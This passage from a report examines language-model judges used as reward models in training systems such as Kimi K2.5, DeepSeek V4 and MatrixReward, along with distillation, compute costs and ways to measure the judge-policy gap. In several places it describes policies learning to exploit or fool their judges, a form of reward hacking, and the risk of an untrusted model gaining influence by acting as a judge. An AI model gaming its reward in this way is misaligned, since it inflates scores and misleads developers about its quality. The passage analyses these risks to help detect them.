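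For K2.5, Moonshot used judges in more kinds of work, including programming, web search and creating documents and other products. The judges score qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and appearance, and their scores are added to rewards from automatic checks. A policy that gets an undeservedly high score for a web page's appearance may still lose reward if the page doesn't work. The amount of protection depends on the relative size of the two rewards, which Moonshot doesn't state in its description. Moonshot also uses different rubrics for different kinds of task, to make it harder for the policy to exploit any single set of preferences.

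Developers also have to recheck a judge when they revise it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models for "sovereign AI", describes judges calibrated against the preferences of subject experts. The developers could not ask experts to review the judge again after every change to its prompt, rubric or underlying model, so they first ran a quick test of how reliably each new version told answers apart.

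This test can reject useless judges, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that always preferred the longest answer would tell answers apart very reliably. The Thomson developers therefore still judge whether a reward is valid by its agreement with experts. The same difficulty arises when the judge stays the same and the policy changes, because experts can't review the judge after every training step either.

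### Larger and unreleased models as judges

The research paper *MatrixReward* (2026) used a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters to judge a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion. The smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models wrote the judge's rubrics. The same Qwen3.6 model also graded the final benchmarks, so higher scores could partly reflect the policy learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

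DeepSeek used stronger models in a different way to produce V4. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming. More than ten of these then taught the final model through distillation, without giving it verdicts. The final model π writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the specialists π₁, π₂ and so on. It minimises

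w₁D(π ‖ π₁) + w₂D(π ‖ π₂) + …

where w₁ and w₂ are the specialists' weights and D measures how far the final model's probabilities are from a specialist's. If the model gives two possible tokens 50% each and a specialist gives them 90% and 10%, then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

No judge scores the final model during distillation, so it can't learn to fool one at this stage. But it can inherit whatever the specialists learned from their own judges, including ways to fool them. For tasks without automatic checks, those judges were the specialists themselves. Distillation lets a developer combine several strong models into one, but the developer still needs a way to judge those models.

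The same limit applies to any unreleased model more capable than a developer's public ones. Such a model could judge the smaller models the developer plans to release, but it could not remain more capable than its own successor. Outsiders would also struggle to estimate the capability gap, since public rankings would not include the judge.

Whether the model is suitable as a judge also depends on why it is unreleased. If it is too slow or expensive for customers, it may still be a good judge. If the developer doesn't trust its behaviour, using it as a judge would give it influence over every model it trains.

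### The cost of a verdict for every answer

GRPO compares several answers to each prompt, so the judge has to score all of them. In *MatrixReward*, the policy went through 2,560 prompts three times and wrote eight answers to each prompt every time, for a total of 61,440 answers. A judge that compared every pair would need 28 comparisons for each group of eight.

The cost depends on the number of active parameters, since many large models use only part of the network for each token. As a rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For a policy with N active parameters, writing an answer of L tokens and learning from it therefore takes about 8NL operations. A judge with N_J active parameters that reads the answer and writes a verdict of M tokens takes about 2N_J(L + M). Judging therefore increases the computation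 by a fraction of

(N_J/N) × (1 + M/L)/4

The formula leaves out the prompt, the rubric and the extra compute that long texts need. The table applies it to verdicts that are as long as the answers. The table includes *Kimi K3* (2026), a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. All the examples except the Qwen pairing are hypothetical.

| Judge | Policy | Active parameters, in billions | Extra computation, one verdict per answer | Extra computation, four verdicts per answer |
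|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 and 49 | 13% | 53% |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | 32 and 104 | 15% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | 3 and 8 | 19% | 75% |
| The policy itself | Any | Equal | 50% | 200% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 and 13 | 190% | 750% |

A judge can have more parameters than its policy without needing much compute to run. The Qwen judge is more than four times as large as its policy but uses fewer parameters per token. An earlier model used as a judge can also need little compute if each generation is larger than the last. A judge with many more active parameters than the policy is an obvious way to create a large capability gap, but it takes a lot of compute to run.

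Judging each criterion separately multiplies the computation, as the last column shows for a rubric with four criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that needs less computation. The judge reads the answer and the criterion but writes nothing, and a simple classifier estimates from the judge's internal state how likely the answer is to meet the criterion. M in the formula is then zero, which halves the extra computation compared with writing a verdict of the same length as the answer. But developers have no written reasons to inspect when a score looks wrong.

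For very long tasks, an older judge can need more computation than a newer one. DeepSeek estimates that at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as the previous model, V3.2. Judging an attempt of that length with V3.2 would therefore take almost four times as much computation per token, assuming V3.2 could handle the length.

Self-judging could save a developer from running a second trillion-parameter model. Moonshot runs training and answer-writing on the same machines, and can load new weights for Kimi K2 into the answer-writing system in less than 30 seconds. A judge with the same weights could use that system too. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes the feedback from self-judging as scalable. Developers may therefore choose self-judging partly for convenience, so its use by two of them is only weak evidence that it produces the most accurate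 rewards.

### Measuring the gap during a real run

The descriptions of the judges for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 include no measurements of the capability gap between judge and policy during a run, or of the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a judge kept up with its policy or whether other parts of the training made up for a judge that fell behind.

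Some of these measurements would take little extra work. Moonshot already runs the current policy on tasks with known answers to update the judge. If it set some of these tasks aside, it could regularly have the judge assess new attempts at them and count the judge's mistakes. This would need no extra human labels, but it would only cover tasks that a program can check.

For open-ended tasks, experts would have to compare pairs of the policy's answers at the start and end of training. If the judge agreed with the experts on 80% of pairs at the start and 70% at the end, a standard statistical test with 400 pairs each time would detect the decline about nine times out of ten. As with Wu and colleagues' software agents, the decline could also mean that the answers had become harder to compare.
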